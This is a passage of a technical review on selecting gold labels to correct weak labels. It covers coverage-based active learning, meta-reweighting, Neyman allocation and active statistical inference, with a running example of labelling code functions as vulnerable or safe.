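An item's typicality is 1 divided by its average distance to its *K* nearest neighbours, so items in crowded regions have high typicality. Hacohen and colleagues use *K* = 20. If the company kept its 60 validation labels out of training and counted only the 60 labels from its trial, it would make 60 + 180 = 240 clusters of about 42 functions each.

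ProbCover, which Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, draws a ball of radius δ around each gold-labelled item and tries to get as much of the pool as possible inside at least one ball. The reason is a limit on the error of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest gold item:

error ≤ (share of items outside every ball) + (share of items with a differently labelled item within δ)

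If 10% of the pool lies outside every ball and 5% of items have a differently labelled item within δ, the error is at most 15%. A larger δ leaves fewer items outside the balls, but more items then have a differently labelled item within δ.

Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, object that ProbCover treats an item at a distance of 0.99δ as fully covered and one at 1.01δ as not covered at all. Their rule, MaxHerding, uses a similarity that falls gradually with distance *d*, usually exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls. Coverage is the average similarity between each item in the pool and its closest gold-labelled item. MaxHerding repeatedly picks the item that raises this average most, and this always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

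Suppose nine functions lie in a two-dimensional space and the budget covers two gold labels. Seven form one group, at (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1.1, 0.3), (1.1, −0.3) and (1.2, 0). The other two lie far to the right, at (5, 0) and (5, 1).

| Rule | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|
| TypiClust (*K* = 2) | (1.2, 0) | (5, 0) |
| ProbCover (δ = 1) | (0, 0) | any of the three at the group's right edge |
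| MaxHerding (σ = 1) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) or (5, 1) |

ProbCover's first ball contains four functions. The three at the group's right edge lie between 1.14 and 1.2 from (0, 0), just outside the ball, and they outnumber the distant pair, so they get the second label. With δ = 1.2, the first ball would contain all seven functions in the group, and the second label would go to the pair. Under MaxHerding, the three edge functions already have a similarity of about 0.5 to (0, 0), so labelling one of them would add at most 1.37 to the total similarity, compared with 1.61 for labelling one of the pair. TypiClust picks from both groups, but its first pick is at the edge of the larger one because the functions are most crowded there.

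Bae and colleagues compared the rules on four image datasets, mostly using representations learned without labels and a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest labelled example. MaxHerding generally did best, although ProbCover did better on one dataset. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class photo dataset, ProbCover's accuracy varied greatly with δ, while MaxHerding's hardly changed with σ. When some classes were much rarer than others, MaxHerding's lead over TypiClust grew, and ProbCover's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more labels. This is a reason to prefer MaxHerding for the company's pool, since vulnerable functions are often rare. TypiClust can also run out of typical items over several rounds, and *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) reports cases where TypiClust stopped before using the whole budget.

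### Why the best examples change with the budget

Hacohen and colleagues argue that a learner should label typical examples when the budget is small and atypical ones when it is large. They divide the pool into an easy region, which a model can learn from few labels, and a hard region, which takes many more. If the easy region holds a share *p* of the pool, the model's error is

*p* · *E*(*m*₁) + (1 − *p*) · *E*(α*m*₂)

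where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions, *E*(*m*) is the error after *m* labels, and α is small when hard labels teach the model slowly.

Their example uses *p* = 0.8, α = 0.1 and an error that falls exponentially. Suppose *E*(*m*) = *e*^(−*m*/10) and the learner has so far picked examples at random for labelling.

| Labels so far | Error removed by one more easy label | Error removed by one more hard label |
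|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 points | 0.19 points |
| 100 | 0.003 points | 0.16 points |

With 20 labels, the easy region still has plenty of error that a single label can reduce. With 100, the model has almost learned the easy region, and nearly all the remaining error is in the hard region. The best region to label switches from easy to hard at about 47 labels.

The argument assumes that the model learns each region separately. In a large language model, a label on an ordinary function may also improve predictions on unusual ones, which would move the switching point or make the switch more gradual.

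Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on several image datasets, adding one to ten labels per class in each round. They trained networks on the labelled images alone, linear classifiers on representations learned without labels, and networks that also learned from the unlabelled images. TypiClust beat random selection in all three setups, while the older selection rules, including uncertainty sampling and core-set selection, did no better than random. With ten labels chosen by TypiClust on CIFAR-10, a network that also used unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

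Much of that improvement probably comes from covering all the classes. Ten random images would on average include only six or seven of the ten classes, and the network cannot learn the labels of the others. TypiClust's selections were closer to the true class balance. TypiClust also beat random sets with equal numbers from each class, so typicality seems to help as well. Covering every class would help much less in a yes/no task with 180 labels, unless one class is very rare.

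Uncertainty sampling does badly when few images are labelled, even if the uncertainty estimates come from a well-trained network. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training another network on the whole of CIFAR-10 with correct labels and using its uncertainty to select images. Choosing the most uncertain images did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling, which relies on a network trained on only a few images. Difficult images are probably poor training data for a network that has seen few examples, however accurately we identify them.

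Uncertainty-based rules outperform coverage-based ones at larger budgets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bae and colleagues, MaxHerding, a coverage-based method, did best when each round added 100 labels, though margin sampling had caught up by the end. When each round added 1,000 labels, uncertainty-based rules did best.

### Is a weakly trained model still at a small budget?

The company's 180 gold labels come to 90 per class if the classes are balanced, which is more than the budgets at which TypiClust did best. But the number of gold labels is a poor guide here, because the argument depends on how much of the task the model has already learned, and it can learn a good deal from weak labels before it is trained on any gold ones.

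Other work trains the model on artificial or weakly labelled data before selecting examples for gold labels. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) first uses artificial examples whose labels are correct by construction, so that the model has learned the task before it chooses examples for people to annotate. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) lists weakly supervised data among the ways to start active learning without gold labels. Mallen and Belrose's results also fit this approach, since uncertainty sampling seemed to help only when there were enough weak labels to train on first, though the differences were within the noise.

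A model that has trained on 10,000 weak labels is therefore probably past the small-budget stage on most of the pool. It may still be at that stage, or worse off, where the weak labels are consistently wrong. For example, a model that has learned to call test functions vulnerable needs gold labels on ordinary test functions to unlearn that rule, and labels on unusual ones near the boundary would correct it less. The company could use most of the 180 labels on uncertain items and reserve some for typical items in clusters where its random gold labels revealed confident errors. No experiment has tested this division on a weakly trained language model.

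*Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) proposes a single rule that combines coverage with uncertainty and shifts between them as the budget grows, because what counts as a small or large budget varies by problem. The paper reports that this rule matches or beats the best existing method in essentially all its tests. But like uncertainty sampling, the rule may neglect examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence, so the company would still need to label some examples chosen by coverage alone or at random. The company can also use an early labelling round to test which kind of rule suits its budget.

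### Tests with language models

Most evidence for selecting examples by coverage comes from image data. The closest large test with language models is by Pandia and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday reasoning, ranging from 1% to 75% of the data. They used five scores to pick the most difficult examples, based on measures such as the model's confidence in the correct answer during training.

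Random selection often matched or beat these scores. To find out why, Pandia and colleagues grouped the representations into clusters and measured how much each subset's distribution across the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed least. Subsets that differed more gave lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. If these correlations pool subsets of different sizes, they partly reflect size rather than coverage, because larger subsets resemble the full dataset more and train better models.

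They then tried choosing one example at random from each cluster, with as many clusters as examples to select. This matched random selection on the three datasets and occasionally beat it. On Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of training data for chatbots, it beat every other method when the selected share was small. A random sample already covers a uniform dataset well, so a coverage rule can improve on it only when the data contain many kinds of example, some of them rare.

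This study tested which labelled examples to train on and used no weak labels. All its examples already had correct labels, and some of the difficulty scores relied on those labels, so a company choosing which labels to buy could not compute those scores.

Results for smaller models are mixed. In *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025), choosing representative texts for the first batch of labels gave FLAN-T5 86.9% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for random texts. The same approach lowered BART's accuracy from 75.1% to 61.4%. After two more batches, FLAN-T5 with random texts had reached 88.4%, within one percentage point of every variant that began with representative texts. *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025) also reports higher accuracy from diverse examples when a prompted language model has only a handful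 of labels. These results suggest that coverage matters most for the first few labels, and the company's 60 random trial labels may already provide much of that benefit.

### How gold labels set the weights of weak ones

Coverage has a further use if the company reweights its weak labels instead of fine-tuning on the gold ones last. Choosing the weights, each between 0 and 1, is a *two-level optimisation*, because one minimisation sits inside another:

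- inner level: θ*(*w*) = the model parameters that minimise (1/*N*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *f*ⱼ(θ)
- outer level: choose the weights *w* to minimise (1/*M*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(θ*(*w*))

Here *f*ⱼ is the model's loss on weakly labelled item *j*, *g*ᵢ is its loss on gold-labelled item *i*, and *N* and *M* are the numbers of weak and gold labels. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every set of weights, so practical algorithms repeat three short steps.

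1. Take a trial training step using the current weights.
2. Calculate how a change in each weight would affect the loss on the trusted set after that step, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
3. Return to the model as it was before the trial step and take a real step with the new weights.

The second step depends on *gradients*. An item's gradient records how its loss changes as each model parameter changes. For weak item *j* and gold item *i*, the effect of the weight is

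∂*g*ᵢ/∂*w*ⱼ = −(step size/*N*) · ⟨∇*g*ᵢ, ∇*f*ⱼ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If it is positive, a training step on the weak label also reduces the loss on the gold item, so the algorithm raises the weight. If it is negative, the weight falls.

Reweighting can separate right labels from wrong ones only for weak items that are related to something in the gold set. Suppose the only gold item has the gradient (1, 0). A weak item with the gradient (0.8, 0.2) has an inner product of 0.8 with it and gains weight. Another with (−0.5, 0.1) has an inner product of −0.5 and loses weight. A third with (0, 1) has an inner product of 0, so its weight does not change, whether its label is right or wrong.

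*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses this process mathematically for very wide networks and a yes/no task. If items of the same class are similar and items of different classes are not, the weights of correct labels first rise to 1 and those of wrong labels fall to 0, and they stay there while the model learns the trusted set. Once the model fits the trusted set almost perfectly, the gold loss gives little signal, approximation errors dominate the updates, and wrong labels can regain weight. A company with only 180 gold labels should therefore watch its validation accuracy and stop training before the model fits the trusted set too closely.

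The trial step also needs a lot of memory and computation when the model is large. Zhang and colleagues replace it with similarities between representations, which take much less computation. Their version reached 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class photo dataset, with 40% of the labels shifted to a related class. The best competing method reached 61.7%. But their experiments used 2,000 gold labels, more than six times the company's whole budget.

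### Choosing the trusted set for reweighting

Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, ask which items to label so that every weak label's weight gets a strong push in one direction or the other. Let *G*ⱼ be item *j*'s gradients from several points in training, joined together. They want the trusted set that maximises

Σⱼ |Σᵢ ⟨*G*ⱼ, *G*ᵢ⟩|

where *j* runs over the weakly labelled items and *i* over the gold-labelled ones. No computer could check every possible set of 180 from 10,000, so they simplify the problem.

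1. Replace the gold items' gradients with cluster centres *C*ᵢ and move the absolute value inside the second sum, which gives Σⱼ Σᵢ |⟨*G*ⱼ, *C*ᵢ⟩|. This changes little if an item's inner products with the centres mostly have the same sign.
2. Write each term as ‖*G*ⱼ‖ · ‖*C*ᵢ‖ · |cos(*G*ⱼ, *C*ᵢ)|, where ‖·‖ is a gradient's length and the cosine measures how closely two gradients line up. The problem then resembles *k*-means, a standard method that repeatedly assigns items to the nearest centre and recalculates each centre. In this weighted version, items with longer gradients have more influence on the centres.
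3. Buy a gold label for the item closest to each final centre.

Computing an example's gradient requires its correct label, which is unknown until after selection. For the usual training loss, the gradient at the model's output is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives a function a 70% chance of being vulnerable and a 30% chance of being safe, the gradient is (0.7, 0.3) − (1, 0) = (−0.3, 0.3) if it is vulnerable, and (0.7, 0.3) − (0, 1) = (0.7, −0.7) if it is safe. The first part, (0.7, 0.3), is the same in both cases. Wu and colleagues carry only this label-free part back through the network and cluster examples by the result. In their tests, 82% to 94% of examples stayed in the same cluster when they used the full gradients instead.

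The method has two versions. The first uses only the last layer, where the label-free gradient is the predicted probabilities multiplied by the item's representation, so it is a form of coverage in representation space that also takes the model's predictions into account. The second samples gradients from several layers. It was usually a little more accurate, but preparing its gradients took 2.5 hours, compared with three minutes for the first. For a large language model, the last-layer version is the practical choice because it needs only forward passes.

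### Results at 60% label noise

Wu and colleagues made 60% of the training labels wrong in two ways. Random errors could change a label to any other, while systematic errors always changed a given class to the same wrong class. They used small image networks and trained them with the same reweighting algorithm for every selection rule in the table.

| How the gold labels were chosen | MNIST digits, systematic errors, 20 gold labels | CIFAR-10, random errors, 50 gold labels | CIFAR-10, systematic errors, 50 gold labels |
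|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted set | 51.7% | 77.7% | 40.2% |
| Random | 85.7% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Most uncertain | 76.4% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary *k*-means on last-layer gradients | 93.8% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Gradient clustering, several layers | 94.3% | 80.4% | 80.9% |

Every method started with gold labels for ten random examples, which were used to train the model that produced the gradients. The selection rule therefore chose only ten of the 20 labels on the digits, but gradient clustering still beat random selection by 8.6 points. Ordinary *k*-means came within half a point of gradient clustering, so most of the gain there came from clustering rather than the special weighting. On CIFAR-10 with systematic errors, ordinary *k*-means did no better than random selection, so the weighting and the extra layers seem to have mattered more.

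Reweighting with a badly chosen trusted set can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with random label errors, a randomly chosen trusted set lowered accuracy by about four points compared with no trusted set. In the same setting, fine-tuning on randomly chosen gold labels reached 78.5%, close to the 80.4% for gradient clustering. The correct label is still the most common one in each class when errors are random, but systematic errors make the wrong label more common than the right one. Fine-tuning on a few random gold labels then reached only 23.1% accuracy.

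The learned weights give some evidence for the proposed mechanism. On MNIST with 80% wrong labels, Wu and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the weights separated correct labels from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance level. For the 1,000 items nearest the boundary between classes, AUC was 0.59 with a random trusted set and 0.85 with gradient clustering. Over the whole training set, the gap was much smaller, at 0.92 and 0.95.

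The advantage also shrank when the errors came from real annotators. With these errors, gradient clustering scored 59.3% on CIFAR-100 and random selection scored 57.5%. On CIFAR-10, the annotators' errors did so little harm that no method helped much. A pool with 80% correct labels resembles these cases more than the ones with 60% wrong labels. In a yes/no task, labels that were 60% wrong would be worse than guessing.

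An appendix varies the size of the trusted set on CIFAR-10 with systematic errors, which lets us roughly estimate how many gold labels gradient clustering saves. Gradient clustering reached 76.5% with 20 gold labels, 80.6% with 30, 82.0% with 40 and 81.9% with 50. The appendix has no random baseline, but random selection scored 76.0% with 50 labels in the main experiment. If the two experiments were comparable, gradient clustering would need only 20 labels to match random selection with 50, which is 60% fewer.

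The results from the main experiment and the appendix may not be comparable, because the appendix adds labels ten at a time and retrains after each batch, which may help any selection rule. With 50 labels, choosing the items the model was *most certain* about scored 70.8% in the main experiment and 81.6% in the appendix. If random selection had gained as much from the change of procedure, it would have scored about 87% and gradient clustering would have saved no labels. The 60% figure should therefore be tested against random selection under the same procedure before anyone plans a budget around it.

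### Gold labels from every class

Another way to use a trusted set is to estimate how often the weak supervisor mistakes each class for another, and correct for those errors in training. The estimates form a table with one row per true class. In the company's case, one row gives the chance that a vulnerable function receives each weak label, and the other gives the same chances for a safe function. During training, the model's predicted probabilities are multiplied by this table before they are compared with the weak labels. The model can then predict "vulnerable" without being penalised each time the supervisor marked a vulnerable function safe.

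Each row can be estimated only from gold-labelled items of that row's true class. If the trusted set contains no vulnerable functions, it can't show how often the supervisor misses them. Zhang and colleagues' less compute-intensive reweighting method has the same requirement, because it calculates each weak item's average similarity to the gold items of every class, and that average is undefined for a class with no gold items.

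A random sample can miss a rare class. If 1% of the pool were memory leaks, 180 random gold labels would include fewer than two memory leaks on average, and none about 16% of the time. Coverage rules are more likely to include such a class if it forms its own cluster, but they cannot guarantee it, because they select examples without using the true classes.

The company could instead sample randomly within each group of weak labels, as long as it weights the results by group size. Suppose the supervisor marked 3,000 functions vulnerable and 7,000 safe, and the company buys 90 gold labels in each group. The experts find that 39 of the 90 marked vulnerable are safe, and 9 of the 90 marked safe are vulnerable. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives an estimate of 1,300 false alarms and 700 missed vulnerabilities. The pool then contains about 1,700 + 700 = 2,400 vulnerable functions, of which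 the supervisor misses 700, or 29%. Counting only the gold labels would give 9 missed out of 51 + 9 = 60, or 15%, about half the true rate.

This calculation would not work with TypiClust's picks. The most typical functions in each cluster are probably easier for the supervisor to label than the rest, so the error rate on them would make the weak labels look more reliable than they are. Scaling up the counts cannot correct for that, because the less typical functions had no chance of being chosen.

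## Sampling with unequal probabilities to keep estimates unbiased

A trusted set of only hard examples has the opposite fault and makes the weak labels look worse than they are. If the company used all 180 gold labels on functions where the strong model disagrees with the weak label, the weak supervisor would appear to be right only 33% of the time, instead of 80%.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used weights to correct for oversampling disagreements between two judges. The judges, the language models DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the authors labelled all 252, plus 252 answers on which the judges agreed, and sided with DeepSeek on about 60% of the disagreements. Weighting the two groups by their share of the 3,000 answers gave an estimated overall agreement of 91.4% between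 DeepSeek and the human. Pooling the 504 labels without weights would have given about 77%.

### Inclusion probabilities and weights

An item's *inclusion probability*, π, is its chance of getting a gold label. Each gold-labelled item gets a weight of 1/π, so an item with a 1 in 50 chance counts 50 times. The weighted totals are then correct on average for any selection rule, as long as every item could be selected.

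Suppose the company labels 90 random disagreements and 85 random items on which the strong model agrees with the weak label.

| | Items in pool | Gold labels | π | Weight | Wrong weak labels found | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagrees | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | 16.7 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Model agrees | 8,500 | 85 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Without weights, the error rate would appear to be 70 out of 175, or 40%. The weighted total is 2,000 errors in 10,000 items, which is the correct 20%.

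An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. This one has a margin of error of 6.0 points at 95% confidence, while 175 items drawn at random from the whole pool would give 5.9. Sampling the disagreements six times as heavily did not make the company's estimate more precise, because half of the errors are in the other group and each one found there counts 100 times.

### Neyman's allocation and two-phase studies

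Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, addressed the question of how to divide a sample between groups, which survey statisticians call strata. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) argue that his paper had a pivotal role in turning sampling theory into plans for real large-scale surveys. Under Neyman allocation, the number of items to sample from a group is proportional to

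group size × standard deviation within the group

If a share *r* of the weak labels in a group is wrong, the standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is 0.47 for the disagreements and 0.32 for the agreements. Multiplying these by the group sizes gives 707 and 2,739, so the company should take about 36 of its 175 labels from the disagreements and 139 from the agreements. This lowers the margin of error to 5.1 points. Sampling both groups at the same rate would give 5.2, so nearly all of the improvement comes from dividing the pool into groups.

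If some labels cost more than others, the sample from each group should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per item, according to *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistics office (GUS). If an expert took four times as long to resolve a disagreement as to label an agreement, the company should halve its sampling rate for disagreements relative to agreements.

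Medical researchers face almost the same problem as the company. Hospital databases contain cheap records for every patient, but many are wrong, and auditors can check only some of them against the original charts. In a *two-phase* study, researchers use these records to decide which patients to audit. Not Stats Chat's *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) points out that one optimal two-phase design for regression, by McIsaac and Cook, is Neyman allocation applied to each patient's influence on the result.

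*Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* describes an HIV clinic in Nashville that audits the key records of all its patients, which most hospitals could not afford. Researchers can use these audits to compare sampling designs with the truth. In the clinic's data on 1,595 patients, *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* reports that only 35% of the recorded AIDS-defining events were real, although 89% of patients had the correct status. The death records contained no errors, so auditing them would correct nothing in a study of who died. The best patients to audit therefore depend on the research question.

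*Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* found in simulations that targeted audits gave unbiased estimates that were more precise than those from simple random audits. But the estimates became biased when the charts supplied half or less of the missing information. Weights correct for how items are chosen, so they cannot correct for experts leaving many of the chosen functions undecided.

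### Active statistical inference

Groups are a crude way to describe where errors lie. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own inclusion probability, based on a model's uncertainty. Suppose the company wants to know what share of its functions is vulnerable. Let *f*ᵢ be the weak label of function *i* and *Y*ᵢ its gold label, with 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. Let ξᵢ be 1 if the function receives a gold label and 0 otherwise. Their estimate for a pool of *N* items is

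(1/*N*) Σ [*f*ᵢ + (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ]

The weak labels give a starting estimate, which the gold labels correct. If the supervisor marks 3,000 of 10,000 functions vulnerable, the estimate starts at 30%. A false alarm sampled with an inclusion probability of 2% stands for 50 false alarms and lowers the estimate by 0.5 percentage points. If the pool contains 1,300 false alarms and 700 missed vulnerabilities, the corrections bring the estimate to 24% on average.

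The variance of the estimate is

(1/*N*) (Var(*Y*) + E[(*Y* − *f*)² (1/π − 1)])

where E is an average over items. Var(*Y*) would remain even if every function had a gold label, because the formula treats the pool as a sample from a larger population. The rest comes from errors in weak labels that no expert has checked, and it grows quickly when an item with a large error has a small π.

The best inclusion probabilities follow in four steps.

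1. Let *r* be the expected value of (*Y* − *f*)² for an item. With yes/no labels, (*Y* − *f*)² is 1 when the weak label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so *r* is the weak label's chance of being wrong.
2. Only E[*r*/π] depends on the selection rule. A budget of *k* gold labels fixes the average of π at *k*/*N*.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E[√*r*])² = (E[√(*r*/π) · √π])² ≤ E[*r*/π] · E[π]. So E[*r*/π] cannot fall below (E[√*r*])² · *N*/*k*.
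4. E[*r*/π] reaches this minimum when √(*r*/π) is proportional to √π, which means that π is proportional to √*r*.

An item whose weak label is four times as likely to be wrong should therefore have twice the chance of selection. The derivation assumes that no selection probability π needs to exceed 1, which is safe when the budget covers only a small part of the pool.

### How many labels the best rule saves

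With uniform sampling, π is *k*/*N* for every item, and E[*r*/π] is E[*r*] · *N*/*k*. For a small budget this term makes up almost the whole variance. In the company's case it is about 11, while the terms that do not depend on the selection rule add up to −0.02. Dividing the best rule's minimum by the value for uniform sampling gives

label saving = 1 − (E[√*r*])² / E[*r*]

Suppose the chance *r* that a weak label is wrong is 5% for half the labels and 35% for the other half. The average of *r* is 20%. The average of √*r* is (0.224 + 0.592)/2 = 0.408, and its square is 0.166. The saving is 1 − 0.166/0.2, or about 17%.

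| Where the errors are (20% overall) | Label saving | Labels needed to match 180 uniform ones |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 20% chance of error | 0% | 180 |
| 15% of items have 67% error, 85% have 12% | 14% | 154 |
| Half have 5% error, half have 35% | 17% | 150 |
| 60% have 1% error, 40% have 48.5% | 43% | 103 |

The row with 67% and 12% error describes the company's disagreements and agreements, respectively. Large savings require scores that separate labels that are almost always right from labels that are right only about half the time. Even then, the margin of error at a fixed budget narrows by a smaller percentage than the label saving, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the variance. In the 43% case, 180 well-chosen labels give a margin about 24% narrower than 180 labels sampled uniformly.

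With an overall error of 20%, no set of inclusion probabilities based on *r* can save more than 80%. Reaching that limit would require scores that identify every wrong label exactly, and the company could then correct the labels without any experts.

The formula also uses the weak labels without correcting them. If experts found that almost every weak label in some group was wrong, the formula would sample that group most heavily. Reversing those labels would be better, since the corrected group would need few gold labels. Neyman's formula already accounts for this, because a group in which every label is wrong has a standard deviation of zero.

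### What Zrnic and Candès measured

Zrnic and Candès compared their method with two others. Classical inference labels a random sample and uses no predictions. Their uniform baseline also labels a random sample but combines those labels with predictions from the same model their method uses, so only the comparison with this baseline isolates the effect of choosing which examples to label.

| Quantity estimated | Saving over classical inference | Saving over uniform sampling with the same predictions |
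|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's post-election messaging | over 85% | around 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's | over 70% | around 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | around 80% | over 60% |
| Link between a protein's chemical modification and its disordered structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

Suppose classical inference needs 100 labels to estimate Biden's approval. With the savings in the table, the uniform baseline would need 20 and active inference would need 15. Predictions alone therefore save 80 labels, and selecting which examples to label saves another five.

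The gain is much larger on the income data because the sampling rule draws on more differences between people. It multiplies each person's expected prediction error by that person's influence on the regression result. A company that only wants an error rate can expect savings closer to those in the survey.

The budgets don't count the labels used to train the prediction models. For the survey and the income data, Zrnic and Candès trained each model on half of the available data, which is reasonable for an organisation that has old surveys to train on. When they trained the survey model on only ten labelled people, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses produced savings of about 30% and 35% over the uniform baseline. But the uniform baseline kept the original ten-person model, so these figures combine the effects of selection and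 a better model.

Weak labels can also be so inaccurate that using them makes an estimate less precise. In the company's pool, 24% of functions are vulnerable, so Var(*Y*) is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18, while the average squared error of the weak labels is 0.20. With 180 random gold labels, starting from the weak labels gives a margin of error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.2 for classical inference, which ignores them. Power tuning corrects this by multiplying each weak label by a constant. A constant of about 0.5 would make the variance about a fifth lower than with classical inference.

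### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

The company does not know *r* and has to estimate it from a model's scores. Underestimating it can make the error estimate much less accurate. In the case with 6,000 items at 1% error and 4,000 at 48.5%, the best rule for 180 labels gives the easy items an inclusion probability of about 0.53% and the hard ones 3.7%. Each wrong weak label found among the easy items counts as 188 errors and moves the estimate by 1.9 percentage points.

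Now suppose 500 test functions with wrong weak labels were scored as easy. Zrnic and Candès protect against such mistakes by averaging their rule's inclusion probabilities with uniform ones. They weight the two equally by default when they have no earlier data for tuning.

| Rule | If the scores are accurate | If they miss 500 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| π proportional to estimated √*r* | saves 43% | needs 13% more labels than uniform sampling |
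| Equal mixture with uniform sampling | saves 32% | saves 15% |

The equal mixture is close to ideal here. With the 500 test functions included, the average error among the "easy" items is about 9%, and no rule that treats those items alike could save more than 15%. A smaller uniform share gives less protection against large weights. *Large Language Model Hacking* tests a rule that samples texts by predicted annotation error and mixes in 10% uniform sampling. In the company's pool, that share alone would allow a single item to count as up to 556 items, compared with at most 111 for an equal mixture.

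Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They first collect some gold labels without selection, count them against the budget, and use them to estimate the error at each item. They then consider a range of rules

π proportional to (original rule)^(1 − ρ) · (uniform rule)^ρ

where ρ = 0 keeps the original rule and ρ = 1 gives uniform sampling. The obvious choice is the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. But if the original rule is itself proportional to the estimated size of the error, this test always chooses ρ = 0, because it uses the same estimates to check the rule as to build it.

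Li and colleagues therefore minimise the variance under the worst plausible mistakes in the estimates. They let the estimated squared errors differ from the true ones by a total distance of up to *c*, which they set by cross-validation. The worst case adds *c* · √(Σ 1/πᵢ²) to the sum they minimise, which heavily penalises very small inclusion probabilities. When the error estimates are poor, *c* is large and sampling becomes closer to uniform.

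On the survey data, this method did at least as well as both uniform and active sampling, however many initial labels it had. Li and colleagues also ran tests on three text tasks, including finding misinformation in headlines, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence. Sampling by confidence alone often gave very wide intervals because GPT-4o was overconfident, while the robust method was essentially never worse than uniform sampling. The theoretical guarantee applies to large samples, and they warn that a poor choice of which mistakes to treat as plausible can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

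*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces OPAL, which replaces the fixed rule with a smooth curve from uncertainty score to inclusion probability. OPAL chooses the curve's shape to minimise the estimated variance within the budget. Because the curve has only a few adjustable parameters, one noisy score cannot produce an extreme probability by itself. OPAL can also target quantities other than averages, such as the ratio of the odds of a disease in two groups, and it divides the budget between the groups accordingly.

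Ma and Candès tested OPAL on 19,596 chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. OPAL was as precise as classical inference would be with nearly three times as many labels. That figure includes the benefit of the predictions, because Ma and Candès measure effective sample size against classical inference, which doesn't use them. Li and colleagues measure it against uniform sampling that already has predictions, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. OPAL also beat both uniform and ordinary active sampling on the X-rays. On 746 breast cancer images with a poor classifier, sampling in proportion to uncertainty was about as precise as classical inference, and OPAL was more precise than both.

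Neither method can distinguish the 500 test functions from correctly labelled functions with the same score. But the company would find the problem from its 120 random gold labels, because about seven of the weak labels on "easy" items would be wrong, while the scores predict fewer than one.

### Choosing human labels to check a model judge

Many developers now use a language model to judge other models' answers and ask people to check only some of its verdicts. This is also a problem of estimating a weak supervisor's accuracy. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) treats it as a two-phase study in which the judge rates every answer and people rate a subsample. Kim shows how to calculate the number of human ratings needed for a given statistical power, and finds that a study is more efficient if more of those ratings go to the kinds of answer where the judge's ratings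 predict human ones poorly.

The best sample depends on whether the developer wants to measure one judge's accuracy or compare two judges. If the study of financial models had aimed to measure DeepSeek's accuracy, Neyman allocation would have assigned only about 80 of the 504 human labels to disagreements. But two judges can differ in accuracy only on answers where they disagree, so labelling all 252 disagreements was the right way to find out which was better.

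In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) measure how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. They give up unbiasedness to reduce the typical size of the error.

1. Have several other language models score every answer, and calculate how well the judge agrees with them across the full set.
2. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that the human budget allows.
3. Pick the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement on the full set.
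4. Have people score that subset, and calculate the judge's agreement with them.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, which corresponds to 32.5% fewer human annotations. The gain depends on the other models resembling the human raters. If they don't, the chosen subset should be little worse than a random one, since all 20 candidate subsets were drawn at random. The method improves a single estimate but does not provide the kind of confidence interval that known inclusion probabilities allow.

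A developer who checks many judges or tasks at once can also use the method in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), which learns the typical size of the bias across all the tasks and corrects each estimate only partly. Fully correcting each estimate with a few human labels removes the bias but adds a lot of noise, so partial correction gives shorter intervals.

### What changes when the labels train a model

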